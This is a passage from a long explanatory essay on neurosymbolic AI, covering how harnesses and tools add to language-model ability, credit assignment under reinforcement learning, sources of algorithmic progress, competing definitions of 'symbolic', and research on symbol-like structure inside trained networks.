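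Brown does not object to tools. In a test of chess, he would let a model call a program that checks whether a move is legal, but he would not let a harness undo an illegal move so the model can try again, because a robot that breaks something cannot undo it. He also disagrees with Marcus about world models. Brown told Latent Space that language models develop them implicitly as they grow, so engineers need not build explicit ones. Sutton, also a critic of symbolic methods, denies that language models have world models at all.

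In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic wrote that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early when its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, appeared to be running out. The harness therefore periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer removed the resets. The harness had also split each job into short "sprints", which the engineer removed because Opus 4.6 could work on a music-production program for over two hours without them.

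The engineer kept other parts of the harness, including a separate planner and evaluator. Without the planner, Opus 4.6 built applications with fewer features. The evaluator found, among other faults, that the music program's record button switched on and off but recorded nothing. An earlier, radically simplified version of the harness had failed to match the original's performance. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves as developers attempt harder tasks.

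The team behind Claude Code keeps a framed copy of *The Bitter Lesson* on the wall, according to *All insights*, a collection of podcast notes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a constant choice between engineering work that might extend a capability by 10 to 20 percent and waiting for the next model. For Opus 5, the team deleted 80 percent of the agent's system prompt, the instructions that come before any task. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* describes the method as removing the whole prompt, watching where the model fails, and putting back only the lines that fix a failure.

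Much of what these engineers removed was advice about how to work, the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. Little of it was symbolic in the strict sense, since a system prompt is ordinary English and the planner and evaluator are language models. The more conventional software has lasted better. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service with a permanent log of events and a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code. The company expects to keep replacing harnesses but thinks Claude will still need somewhere to store information and somewhere to compute. The service also keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox, and improvements in the model are no reason to stop doing so. The laboratories' experience is therefore good evidence that models need fewer instructions and workarounds as they improve, but only weak evidence that they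 will stop needing interpreters.

### The calculator analogy

People who credit learning often compare a model that uses tools to a person with a calculator. The calculator multiplies, but the person has to see that the problem requires multiplication, enter the right numbers and notice if the answer is absurd. A model likewise has to choose when to call a tool and what input to give it.

Reinforcement learning can teach this without changing the tool. In a simple version, the model attempts a problem many times, sometimes with code and sometimes without, and each attempt earns a reward R of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then changes the model's weights θ by

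Δθ = η (R − b) Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where η is again the step size, b is the average reward, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the model gave to the token a_t after the text s_t. The sum covers only tokens that the model wrote, including its tool calls, and leaves out what the interpreter returned. Suppose half the attempts at a long multiplication use code and 90 percent of those succeed, against 10 percent of the rest. The average reward is 0.5, so R − b averages +0.4 for attempts with code and −0.4 for those without. The model becomes more likely to call the interpreter on such problems, and nobody has written a rule about when to do so.

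Models can get much better at using the same tool. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, using the same setup, in which a model summarises its own earlier work when its context fills up. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent however much room it had for this, Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent, and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent. The models differ in other ways too, so better summaries may not account for the whole gain. Models playing the game Pokémon could keep notes in files. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten well-organised files and three gym badges.

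Proponents of neurosymbolic AI reply that the measured ability belongs to the whole system. Most people can reliably multiply two 12-digit numbers only with a calculator. Learning when to use it does not teach them to do the multiplication themselves, and the answer is still exact because the calculator computes it.

Both sides can be right, because there is no single correct way to divide credit for a joint result. Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 problems alone and 80 with an interpreter, and the interpreter solves none alone. Removing the interpreter lowers the number solved by 50, and removing the model lowers it by 80, so the two losses add up to 130, more than the 80 problems solved together. Learning better explains why systems improved from one year to the next while their tools stayed much the same, while the interpreter better explains why a system gets long calculations exactly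 right.

### What algorithmic progress includes

Even if training explains the progress, it remains an open question what about training improved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, though he still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. By contrast, Brown (2026), in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, attributes progress since 2019 mainly to more data and computation.

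Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some level of ability and a new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is tenfold. Epoch AI estimates such gains statistically, by separating improvement due to more training computation from improvement due to better software. Better software can include a new network design, cleaner data or a better form of reinforcement learning, so the total does not show which of them mattered.

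Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to gains in capability. Kaplan's data include pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The index combines results from different test setups, so small differences in score mean little. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, although tool use was also spreading at the time.

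Other evidence suggests that progress has come mostly from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, so the relative gains may differ in full-size models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but much more in large ones.

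None of these categories separates neural from symbolic methods. Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming often takes its rewards from a verifier, a symbolic program such as a test suite. Marcus also treats the rule-based programs that generate some training data as symbolic. A gain that Kaplan would class as algorithmic may therefore depend on symbolic programs during training, even if the finished model answers without them. To measure that dependence, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, once with exact verifiers and once with another neural network judging the answers.

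## The view that networks learn symbols of their own

Some researchers think that a network trained on language, code or mathematics learns to represent structure much as a symbol system does, although nobody designed it to. If they are right, a language model has something like symbols inside it even without its Python interpreter, contrary to what people assume when they argue over whether the network or the interpreter deserves the credit. Researchers disagree about how closely these representations resemble symbols, and the main positions date from the 1980s.

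### Three accounts of the same network

Suppose a network can swap the subject and object of short sentences, turning "dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs". A symbolic program could do this with one rule that rewrites "x VERB y" as "y VERB x". The eliminative and implementational positions that Pinker and Prince described, and Smolensky's limitivism, differ on how that rule relates to the numbers inside the network.

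Eliminativists hold that nothing in the network corresponds to x or y, so a theory of the network can drop the rule. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) associates this position with Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland. In 2010 McClelland and several co-authors called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

An implementationalist holds that a network can do this reliably only if it contains a symbol system, in which some states stand for "dogs" and "cats", others mark the subject and the object, and the rule describes exactly how these states change. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this view, as did Marcus in the 1990s.

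Limitivism is the position of Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. On this account the network does have states that act as symbols, and the rule explains most of what it does, but only approximately. To explain the remaining errors, a theorist has to go down to the numbers. Smolensky's tensor product representations show how this could work. Leaving out the verb, the network might store the sentence as

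S = f_dogs ⊗ r_subject + f_cats ⊗ r_object

where the f vectors stand for words, the r vectors stand for roles, and each has length 1. To find the subject, the network multiplies S by the subject's role vector:

S · r_subject = f_dogs + (r_object · r_subject) f_cats

If the two role vectors are at right angles, the term in brackets is 0 and the result is exactly "dogs". If they overlap by 0.2, the result is "dogs" with a fifth of "cats" mixed in. That is usually close enough to pick the right word, but in a long sentence the unwanted parts of other words add up and can cause a mistake. As the overlap shrinks towards zero, the network approaches a symbol system. Smolensky named other limits of this kind, such as the number of units or the learning time growing towards infinity.

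He expected the symbolic description to fit closely when someone consciously follows a rule, and only roughly when they rely on intuition. He also suggested that a network that could use language could store rules as sentences and follow them one at a time, which resembles what reasoning models now do in a chain of thought.

Smolensky's critics disagreed about how to classify his view. One commentator thought he had defined the eliminative stance, while another called his view a strong form of implementationalism. Smolensky attributed the disagreement to the assumption that these are the only two options.

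McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, argue that limitivism is probably right about today's language models, partly because symbolic descriptions of the models' internal states predict their behaviour well but imperfectly. The imperfect fit is not conclusive on its own, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong symbols.

### What a mind's abilities can prove

Griffiths and colleagues argue that if networks can learn to process structure, three abilities that researchers had long treated as signs of symbols in the human mind are no longer strong evidence for them. The first is compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. The second is productivity, the ability to produce and understand new structures, with no fixed limit on their number. The third is the ability to learn from a few examples, which depends on what a learner assumes before seeing any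 data. Marcus's network could not copy odd numbers because it lacked the right assumption.

Networks now show a good deal of all three. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67 percent of sentences had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Large models can also learn a task from a few examples in their input.

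Griffiths and colleagues judge these abilities against those of people, who also fall short of the symbolic ideal. Few people can understand "the mouse the cat the dog chased ate died", although it is grammatical. Both people and language models are more likely to misjudge an argument's logic when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

The conclusion depends on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. At the computational level, a theory states what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. At the algorithmic level, it states which representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem. A third level covers the physical parts. In Marr's example of flight, aerodynamics explains why a wing produces lift, and a study of feathers, muscles and bones explains how a bird flies.

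The past tense can be described at the same two levels. The rule x + "ed" states what English requires of a regular verb, so it belongs to the computational level. A one-line program and Rumelhart and McClelland's network are two algorithms for producing those forms, though the network is less accurate. Someone who hears only the correct answer "walked" cannot tell which of them produced it. Griffiths and colleagues therefore use symbols at the computational level, to describe the problems that minds and networks solve, but think the old evidence no longer supports symbols at the algorithmic level.

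An implementationalist can accept all of these findings and reply that the networks succeed because they have learned to implement symbol systems. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility and call for studies of networks' internal workings to test it. Their argument is strong against the claim that a mind must start with symbols, but much weaker against the claim that a capable mind ends up with them.

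### Lake and Baroni's experiment

One of the results behind this argument comes from an experiment by Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Brenden Lake is also among the authors of the later argument. He and Marco Baroni taught people and a network a tiny artificial language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Four words each name a colour. "Dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words are functions:

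- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red red red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue red.

The functions can combine. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "wif blicket dax" means green red green and "kiki" puts the blue of "lug" in front of it. The participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new sentences, with the examples still in view.

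The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning, which means practising on many small learning problems so as to get better at learning itself. They used 100,000 problems, called episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules. Within an episode the network received some study examples D_k together with a new sentence x, and had to produce the right row of circles y. Training looked for one set of weights θ that made the total error small across all episodes:

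minimise Σ_k Σ_(x,y) L(f_θ(x, D_k), y)

Here L measures how far the network's answer is from y. "Dax" could mean red in one episode and be a function in the next, so memorising its meaning did not help, and the network had to work out the meanings from D_k each time. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the language that people had learned, which they had kept out of training.

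The 25 participants whose results counted gave the systematic answer 80.7 percent of the time, and the network did so 82.4 percent of the time. On sentences that needed longer outputs than any in the study examples, the figures were 72.5 percent for people and 77.8 percent for the network. Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into the training answers at roughly the rate at which people made them, which makes the near match less surprising. When the best network gave its single most likely answer instead of a random sample, it got every test sentence right.

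A comparison on SCAN, an existing test in which a network translates commands into actions, gives clearer evidence that the network's success came from practice. In one part of the test, "jump" appears in training only by itself, and the network must then handle commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99 percent of these wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22 percent wrong. But the network with meta-learning got everything wrong on another part of SCAN, which requires longer outputs than those in training, and on new sentence structures in a second test. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems.

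### How systematic the network was

Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They retested a version of the network that was trained without the human errors and that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. Using the same language and study examples, they generated 100 new test sentences and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 sentences, always wrong on 25, and sometimes right on the other 24. On one sentence, its accuracy was 62 percent when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16 percent when that colour was yellow, whereas a rule over variables would apply equally to both.

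The network had practised on functions that repeat a colour two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times, or even once. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules of length four. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although they had practised on three and five. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on such problems, but they did not test this. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that meta-learning achieves compositionality only in a very narrow setting, if at all.

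Goodale and Mascarenhas also renew Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of why every mind is systematic, which good test results alone would not provide. In a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, a mind could store the sentences as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why no mind has just three of them. A defender of learning could answer that minds are alike because they all practise in a world where such sentences occur together. Lake and Baroni similarly suggest that children may sharpen their systematicity through practice. An answer of this kind explains systematicity by the environment, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain it by the design of the mind.

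A network can have symbol-like representations and still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues describe networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made errors when it was the object. Such networks may develop orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in training. This would fit the uneven results on the artificial language, and it would mean that finding symbols inside a network does not guarantee that it behaves like a symbol system.

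These failures occurred in a very small network trained on one kind of problem. They weaken Lake and Baroni's result as support for the wider argument, but they provide little evidence about current language models.

### Learning from people who use symbols

Critics can also object that networks get their structure from symbolic sources, so they show only that a good enough learner can imitate the products of symbolic minds. A program with explicit rules generated Lake and Baroni's 100,000 practice problems. Language models learn from human sentences, computer code and mathematics, and exact verifiers often check their outputs during reinforcement learning.

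Griffiths and colleagues accept the facts and use them to argue that symbols remain essential at the computational level, because networks produce human-like behaviour of this kind only when they learn from data that symbol systems generated. But people learn from such data too, since children grow up surrounded by language and later study arithmetic and logic. Learning from symbols therefore does not by itself distinguish networks from people.

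*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) goes further, proposing that symbols are mainly tools for communication, which people also use to guide and explain their own thinking, while the thinking itself is subsymbolic. On this view, learning from other people's symbols is the normal way to acquire knowledge safely and with little effort. The evidence includes brain recordings of people reading. Activity reflecting a word's length is detectable from about 100 milliseconds after the word appears and is gone by 300, whereas activity reflecting its meaning builds up until about 450. The final pattern is much the same for the English "house" and the Portuguese "casa". This suggests that the brain soon discards the written word. It is not evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the symbols they proposed are not words of English or Portuguese.

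The reply about children works well for an individual but less well for the species, because somebody had to produce structured language before anyone could learn from it. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a learner could develop these abilities without extensive experience of symbol systems.

### Learning from trillions of words

The other objection is that language models learn from trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the roughly 10 to 100 million that a child needs. Models trained on amounts closer to a child's have a much less impressive command of language. People may be able to learn from so much less because they start with something that networks lack, and built-in symbols are an obvious candidate.

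Griffiths and colleagues answer that a network's assumptions can come from training as well as from its design. They compare the trained network's weights to the prior beliefs of a statistical reasoner. After meta-learning or large-scale pretraining, a network can learn a new task from a few examples, so fast learning does not require explicit symbols. But the earlier training can be extensive. Lake and Baroni's network learned a language from 14 examples only after practising on 100,000 sets of problems, and they acknowledge that no child develops this way.

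The argument is therefore incomplete as an account of human minds, and its supporters largely agree. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on child-sized data do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. McCoy and colleagues accept that learning as efficiently as people do might require a built-in disposition towards symbols. The objection matters less for AI systems, because developers can supply the trillions of words, and a network that needed far more data than a child may still have learned symbols.

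## What makes a system symbolic

Marcus calls a language model with a Python interpreter neurosymbolic. Someone could agree with him about what the network and the interpreter each do, and about how much the interpreter helps, and still reject the label. To that extent the dispute is over the definition of "neurosymbolic", and the field has not agreed on one.

### Narrow and broad definitions

"Symbolic" has several senses. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field, it refers broadly to any approach based on explicit symbol manipulation, though people often use it only for methods based on formal logic. Python programs are symbolic in the broad sense. Silver and Mitchell define a symbol even more broadly, as any mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, including sports mascots and statues. By their definition, every word a language model writes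 is a symbol, whether or not an exact rule produced it.

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, propose a much stricter definition of the combined term. It requires a logical language and a belief function, which assigns a degree of belief to each possible state of affairs. When the number of possibilities is finite, neurosymbolic inference means computing

F_θ(φ) = Σ_ω l(φ, ω) b_θ(φ, ω)

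Here φ is a logical formula and ω is an assignment of values to its symbols. In the simplest case, l is 1 if those values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. The belief b_θ usually comes from a neural network with weights θ. In the DeepProbLog example, φ is "the two digits add up to 3" and there are 100 possible pairs of digits. The function l is 1 only for the four pairs that add up to 3, and b_θ is the network's probability for each pair, so the result is the four-term sum that DeepProbLog uses.

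De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this scheme, none of which is a language model that calls tools. Such a model does not fit naturally, because it runs a single program it has written instead of adding up beliefs over every case that satisfies a formula. The definition is broad in another respect, since it does not require the beliefs to come from a neural network.

Belle and Marcus count code interpreters as neurosymbolic, but a footnote in their survey leaves open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Given a description of the problem, it finds the solution by a method that people wrote, whereas a Python interpreter runs whatever method the model wrote. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) treat this difference as minor in *Neuro-Symbolic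 Artificial Intelligence*, a survey with the same main title. In their account, the model translates the problem into a formal notation in both cases, and an external program works out the answer.

### Kautz's six types

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, presented a widely used classification in a 2020 lecture. Its six types differ in how the neural and symbolic parts fit together:

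1. A network takes in symbols and produces symbols, with vectors in between. Machine translation is an example.
2. A symbolic program solves the problem and consults a network. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a search procedure explores possible moves while networks suggest promising ones and estimate who is winning.
3. A network and a symbolic program do different jobs and exchange results. In one such system, a network recognises the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. DeepProbLog also belongs here.
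4. Symbolic knowledge enters a network through its training data. For example, a program can generate random formulas and differentiate them by rule, and a network can then learn from the results to work backwards, which is integration.
5. Logical rules become numerical constraints on training. Logic Tensor Networks give statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is "every cat is an animal", and the network rates a picture 0.9 for "cat" but only 0.6 for "animal". In one common form of fuzzy logic, the rule is then true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.7, and training pushes this figure towards 1.
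6. The network itself carries out full symbolic reasoning, including searches through many combinations. No complete example existed in 2020.

A language model on its own is Type 1, a category so broad that it counts almost any network that handles text as "neurosymbolic". It also partly fits Type 4 if rule-based programs generated some of its training data. A model with a code tool fits Type 3 best, because the network writes the program and the interpreter runs it. It is arguably Type 6, because the network controls when the interpreter runs, but the interpreter's reasoning happens outside the network.

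Proof-search systems can be Type 2 or Type 3. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It is Type 2 because, like AlphaGo, it combines a structured search with a network that guides it. A language model that writes a whole proof and submits it to Lean is closer to Type 3.

Kautz now emphasises tools. His research page, the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving language models "the ability to use formal reasoning tools", and lists his 2025 paper *Tools Are All You Need*. But his classification, which covers only how the parts connect, doesn't account for how much each part contributes, so a model that calls Python to add 2 and 2 has the same type as one that uses Python to check 387 million triples of numbers.

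### The RAIL criteria

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe systems by their positions on four scales:

- Reasoning runs from the implicit pattern-matching of a network to formal reasoning with explicit rules.
- Assurances run from a network that developers trained without any stated requirements, and have to test from outside, to one whose design prevents it from breaking them.
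- Interfacing concerns how people and the system exchange knowledge. It runs from vectors, which people cannot easily read or edit, through natural language to formal notations with a single meaning.
- Learning runs from hand-built systems that do not learn, through learning from data alone, to systems that use existing knowledge to guide their learning and revise that knowledge as they go.

In 2023, Garcez and Lamb described neurosymbolic AI as the principled integration of neural networks with logical reasoning. The new paper, which they wrote with 15 others, allows the symbolic component to be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool.

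AlphaProof offers strong assurances because Lean checks its proofs. People can give it new lemmas (intermediate results), but it cannot explain why it proposes its own. A language model with tools reasons more explicitly than one without, and running or testing its code can filter out some errors. The model may still choose the wrong tool or misuse the result, and many tools reject requests with even minor syntax errors.

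The scales are useful for comparing designs, but they can't be used to decide whether a system is neurosymbolic, because every system has a position on them. Not all four scales run from neural to symbolic. On the learning scale, for example, a hand-written expert system is at one end and a sophisticated hybrid is near the other, with ordinary deep learning in between. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is only qualitative and that using the scales in practice would require formal definitions and measurements.

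### Four tests

Four simpler tests separate the things that people tend to have in mind when they call a system symbolic.

Four tests help show whether a system is symbolic. The first is whether its units are discrete. A token is either "cat" or "dog", while a vector can lie anywhere between the two. The second is whether exact rules act on the form of those units, regardless of their meaning. The rule x + "ed", for example, applies to any verb stem. The third is whether people, the training process or the model itself wrote the rules. The fourth is whether anything guarantees the result.

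| | Discrete units | Exact rules acting on form | Author of the rules | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | In its text, but not in its vectors | None built into the network | Training | None |
| Chain of thought | Yes, in the written steps | Not for choosing the next step | Training, though the model may write rules down | None |
| Call to Python | Yes | Yes | People wrote the language, and the model wrote the program | The output follows from the program |
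| Harness loop | Yes, in its commands and records | For the loop's own steps, but not for the model's choices | Mostly people | Only what a verifier checks, if there is one |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes | People | An accepted proof establishes the formal statement |

The entry on exact rules for a language model covers only what its designers built in. Training may have produced something close to exact rules, for instance by representing words and their grammatical roles separately in the network's vectors, but only a study of the network's internal workings can show whether it has.

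The guarantees in the table begin only after a person or a network has turned the problem into symbols, so they don't cover mistakes made in that step. If o3 writes a program that reads the fourth row of a crossword when the question is about the fourth column, Python will correctly return the row. If someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

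A harness loop can also run forever. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, considers loops in which a language model guesses and a verifier checks, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo. Suppose a problem has three yes-or-no settings and therefore eight possible answers. A symbolic program that crosses off each failed answer needs at most eight guesses. A language model may repeat an answer the verifier has already rejected, so there is no limit to how many guesses it might need. Bembenek proposes that a symbolic program take every step and use the model only for advice on which step to try next. Bad advice would slow the search, but the program would still need at most eight guesses.

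Marcus, Sutton, Kambhampati, Smolensky and McCoy could all accept every entry in the table and still disagree, and much of that disagreement comes from using different tests. Marcus calls a system neurosymbolic if it uses exact rules for part of its work. Sutton objects mainly to knowledge that people write in by hand, so he objects less to a program that a model writes for itself. Kambhampati wants a guarantee that the output is correct, so he requires the programs that check it to be exact. Smolensky and McCoy look for symbols that a network learns in training.

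### Whether all software would count

If a system is neurosymbolic whenever exact rules act on discrete units somewhere inside it, then every deployed language model qualifies, even without tools, and so does a website's password check. In a language model, ordinary code splits the text into tokens before the network runs, draws a random number to pick each new token, and stops when a token marks the end of the answer.

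Rumelhart and McClelland's verb network would also count as neurosymbolic, because it ran as a program on a conventional computer. If "neurosymbolic" covers that network, the word can't be used to describe what they and Pinker disagreed about.

Some published descriptions are broad enough to invite this objection. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* lists if–then statements, Python and even flow charts as symbolic. Chiatti and colleagues call industrial products "implicitly neurosymbolic" when ordinary code around a network enforces requirements. Marcus bases his claim about Claude Code partly on the number of IF-THEN branches in its source code.

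The same essay by Marcus suggests a reply. He writes that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for "an important part of the work". On this view, the important question is which part of the problem the symbolic component solves. Ordinary sampling code does the same job whether the model is writing a poem or multiplying two numbers, whereas a Python interpreter can calculate the product.

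A symbolic program can reduce the number of training examples a system needs, because it solves part of the problem that the network would otherwise have to learn. Jiayuan Mao builds systems that answer questions about objects in pictures. In the article, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, she says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. When a symbolic program handles the relations between objects, her system needs a tenth as many, and it reaches 92 percent with a hundredth as many.

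This reply deals well with password checks and ordinary sampling, but it also makes the label depend on the task. If a model works out an answer in its chain of thought and then writes a program that merely prints it, the interpreter has done none of the problem-solving. But if a developer changes the sampling code so that it never picks a token that would break a programming language's grammar, that code solves part of the problem of writing a valid program. Whether a system is neurosymbolic then becomes a matter of degree, which can't be determined by counting the IF-THEN statements in its source code.

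The symbolic part may also be the easier one. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that large models can now recognise the symbols in raw input, such as the digits in an image, and that the remaining problem is "determining which symbols and what program to use". When o3 uses code to read a crossword column, the network chooses the symbols and the program, and the interpreter runs the program. The interpreter still matters, since ChatGPT misread the column when it apparently worked without code. The reply therefore justifies calling o3 neurosymbolic when it calculates with Python, but it does not show that symbolic methods account for most of what o3 can do, or that every product with a lot of conventional code around a network is neurosymbolic.

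### Questions that do not depend on the definition

Experiments can answer several of the questions behind the dispute, whatever anyone means by "symbolic":

- If researchers change the part of a network's activity that seems to represent the subject of a sentence, does the output change as a rule about subjects would predict? An implementationalist expects an exact match, while a limitivist expects a close one with some errors.
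- If someone alters a step in a model's chain of thought, does the answer change accordingly, or does the model reach the same answer anyway?
- How quickly does accuracy fall as a problem requires more steps, or when unfamiliar words replace familiar ones, as in Kambhampati's renamed Blocks World? A system that applies an exact rule should not be affected by the new words.
- How many more problems does the same model solve with an interpreter, a verifier or a particular harness?
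- How often does a program that a model has written give correct results for inputs unlike those it was tested on?
- When a model produces a mathematical argument that experts find convincing, how often does an error come to light once someone tries to write it in a form that a proof checker accepts?

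## Symbolic structure inside trained networks

Some companies publish the weights of their language models, so researchers can record the vectors inside these models, change them and see how the output changes. Nobody built subjects, objects or variables into the models, so if researchers find anything like them, training produced it. But researchers first have to decide what a symbol would look like in a list of numbers, and simple ways of turning words into vectors have trouble when word order matters.

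### The binding problem

Many studies of network internals assume that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 3). Ignoring the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 3) + (2, 1), which is also (2, 4). The sum records which animals take part but not which one chases the other. Similarly, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would have the same vector, as would "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each element to its position.

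A network could have a separate vector for each pairing of a word with a position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, it would have to learn a million vectors. It also couldn't apply what it learned about cats as subjects to cats as objects, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks whose nodes have no parts.

Smolensky's tensor product representation builds the pairings from reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues use this version of it:

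E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

As before, the f vectors stand for elements, or "fillers", and the r vectors for their roles. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a small table. The network adds the tables for all the pairs. If the subject's role vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the object's is (0.8, −0.6), the two sentences now differ:

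| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats" as subject | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| "Dogs" as object | 0, 0 | 2.4, −1.8 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 1.2, 1.6 | 3.0, −1.0 |
| "Dogs" as subject | 0, 0 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| "Cats" as object | 1.6, −1.2 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 1.6, −1.2 | 2.6, 1.8 |

To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", the network multiplies each row of the sum by the subject's role vector. The first row gives 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2, and the second gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1. The result is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Using the object's role vector instead gives (0, 3), the vector for "dogs". The network can recover "cats" and "dogs" exactly, even though no single number in the table stands for "cats" or for "subject".

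The matrix W then stretches, rotates or resizes the table, and b shifts it. The final vector may look nothing like the table, but a later layer can undo these changes as long as W loses no information.

The role vectors in this example are at right angles to keep the arithmetic easy, but exact recovery doesn't require this. If the subject's role vector were (1, 0) and the object's (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by (1, −0.75) would still pick out the subject, since it gives 1 for the subject's role and 0 for the object's. Exact recovery fails when there are more roles than dimensions. In two dimensions, a third role vector is always a combination of the other two, so the network can read out the fillers only approximately.

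### The DISCOVER experiments

McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER to test whether trained networks represent structure in this way:

1. The researchers specify which fillers and roles an input contains.
2. They train a separate model to match the vectors of the network they are studying. This model can only produce tensor product representations, so training it means finding suitable filler vectors, role vectors, W and b.
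3. They put its vectors into the original network in place of the network's own, and check whether the output is still correct.

The formula is too rigid to fit every network. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, replacing an initial Q with V must change the vector by the same amount in every list of letters.

Tests on small networks show that the method can fail. One network had learned to reverse lists of letters. When each role gave a letter's position counted from both ends, the substituted vectors produced the right list at least 99.98 percent of the time in all ten copies of the network. When every letter had the same role, so that the formula ignored order, the method did very poorly. Ignoring order worked well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, since the original order doesn't matter for that task. McCoy and colleagues also tried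 giving each letter a role that depended on its neighbours, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's verb network did with sounds. This did worse than counting from both ends, although it used 729 roles instead of 21, so having more numbers to adjust does not explain the method's success.

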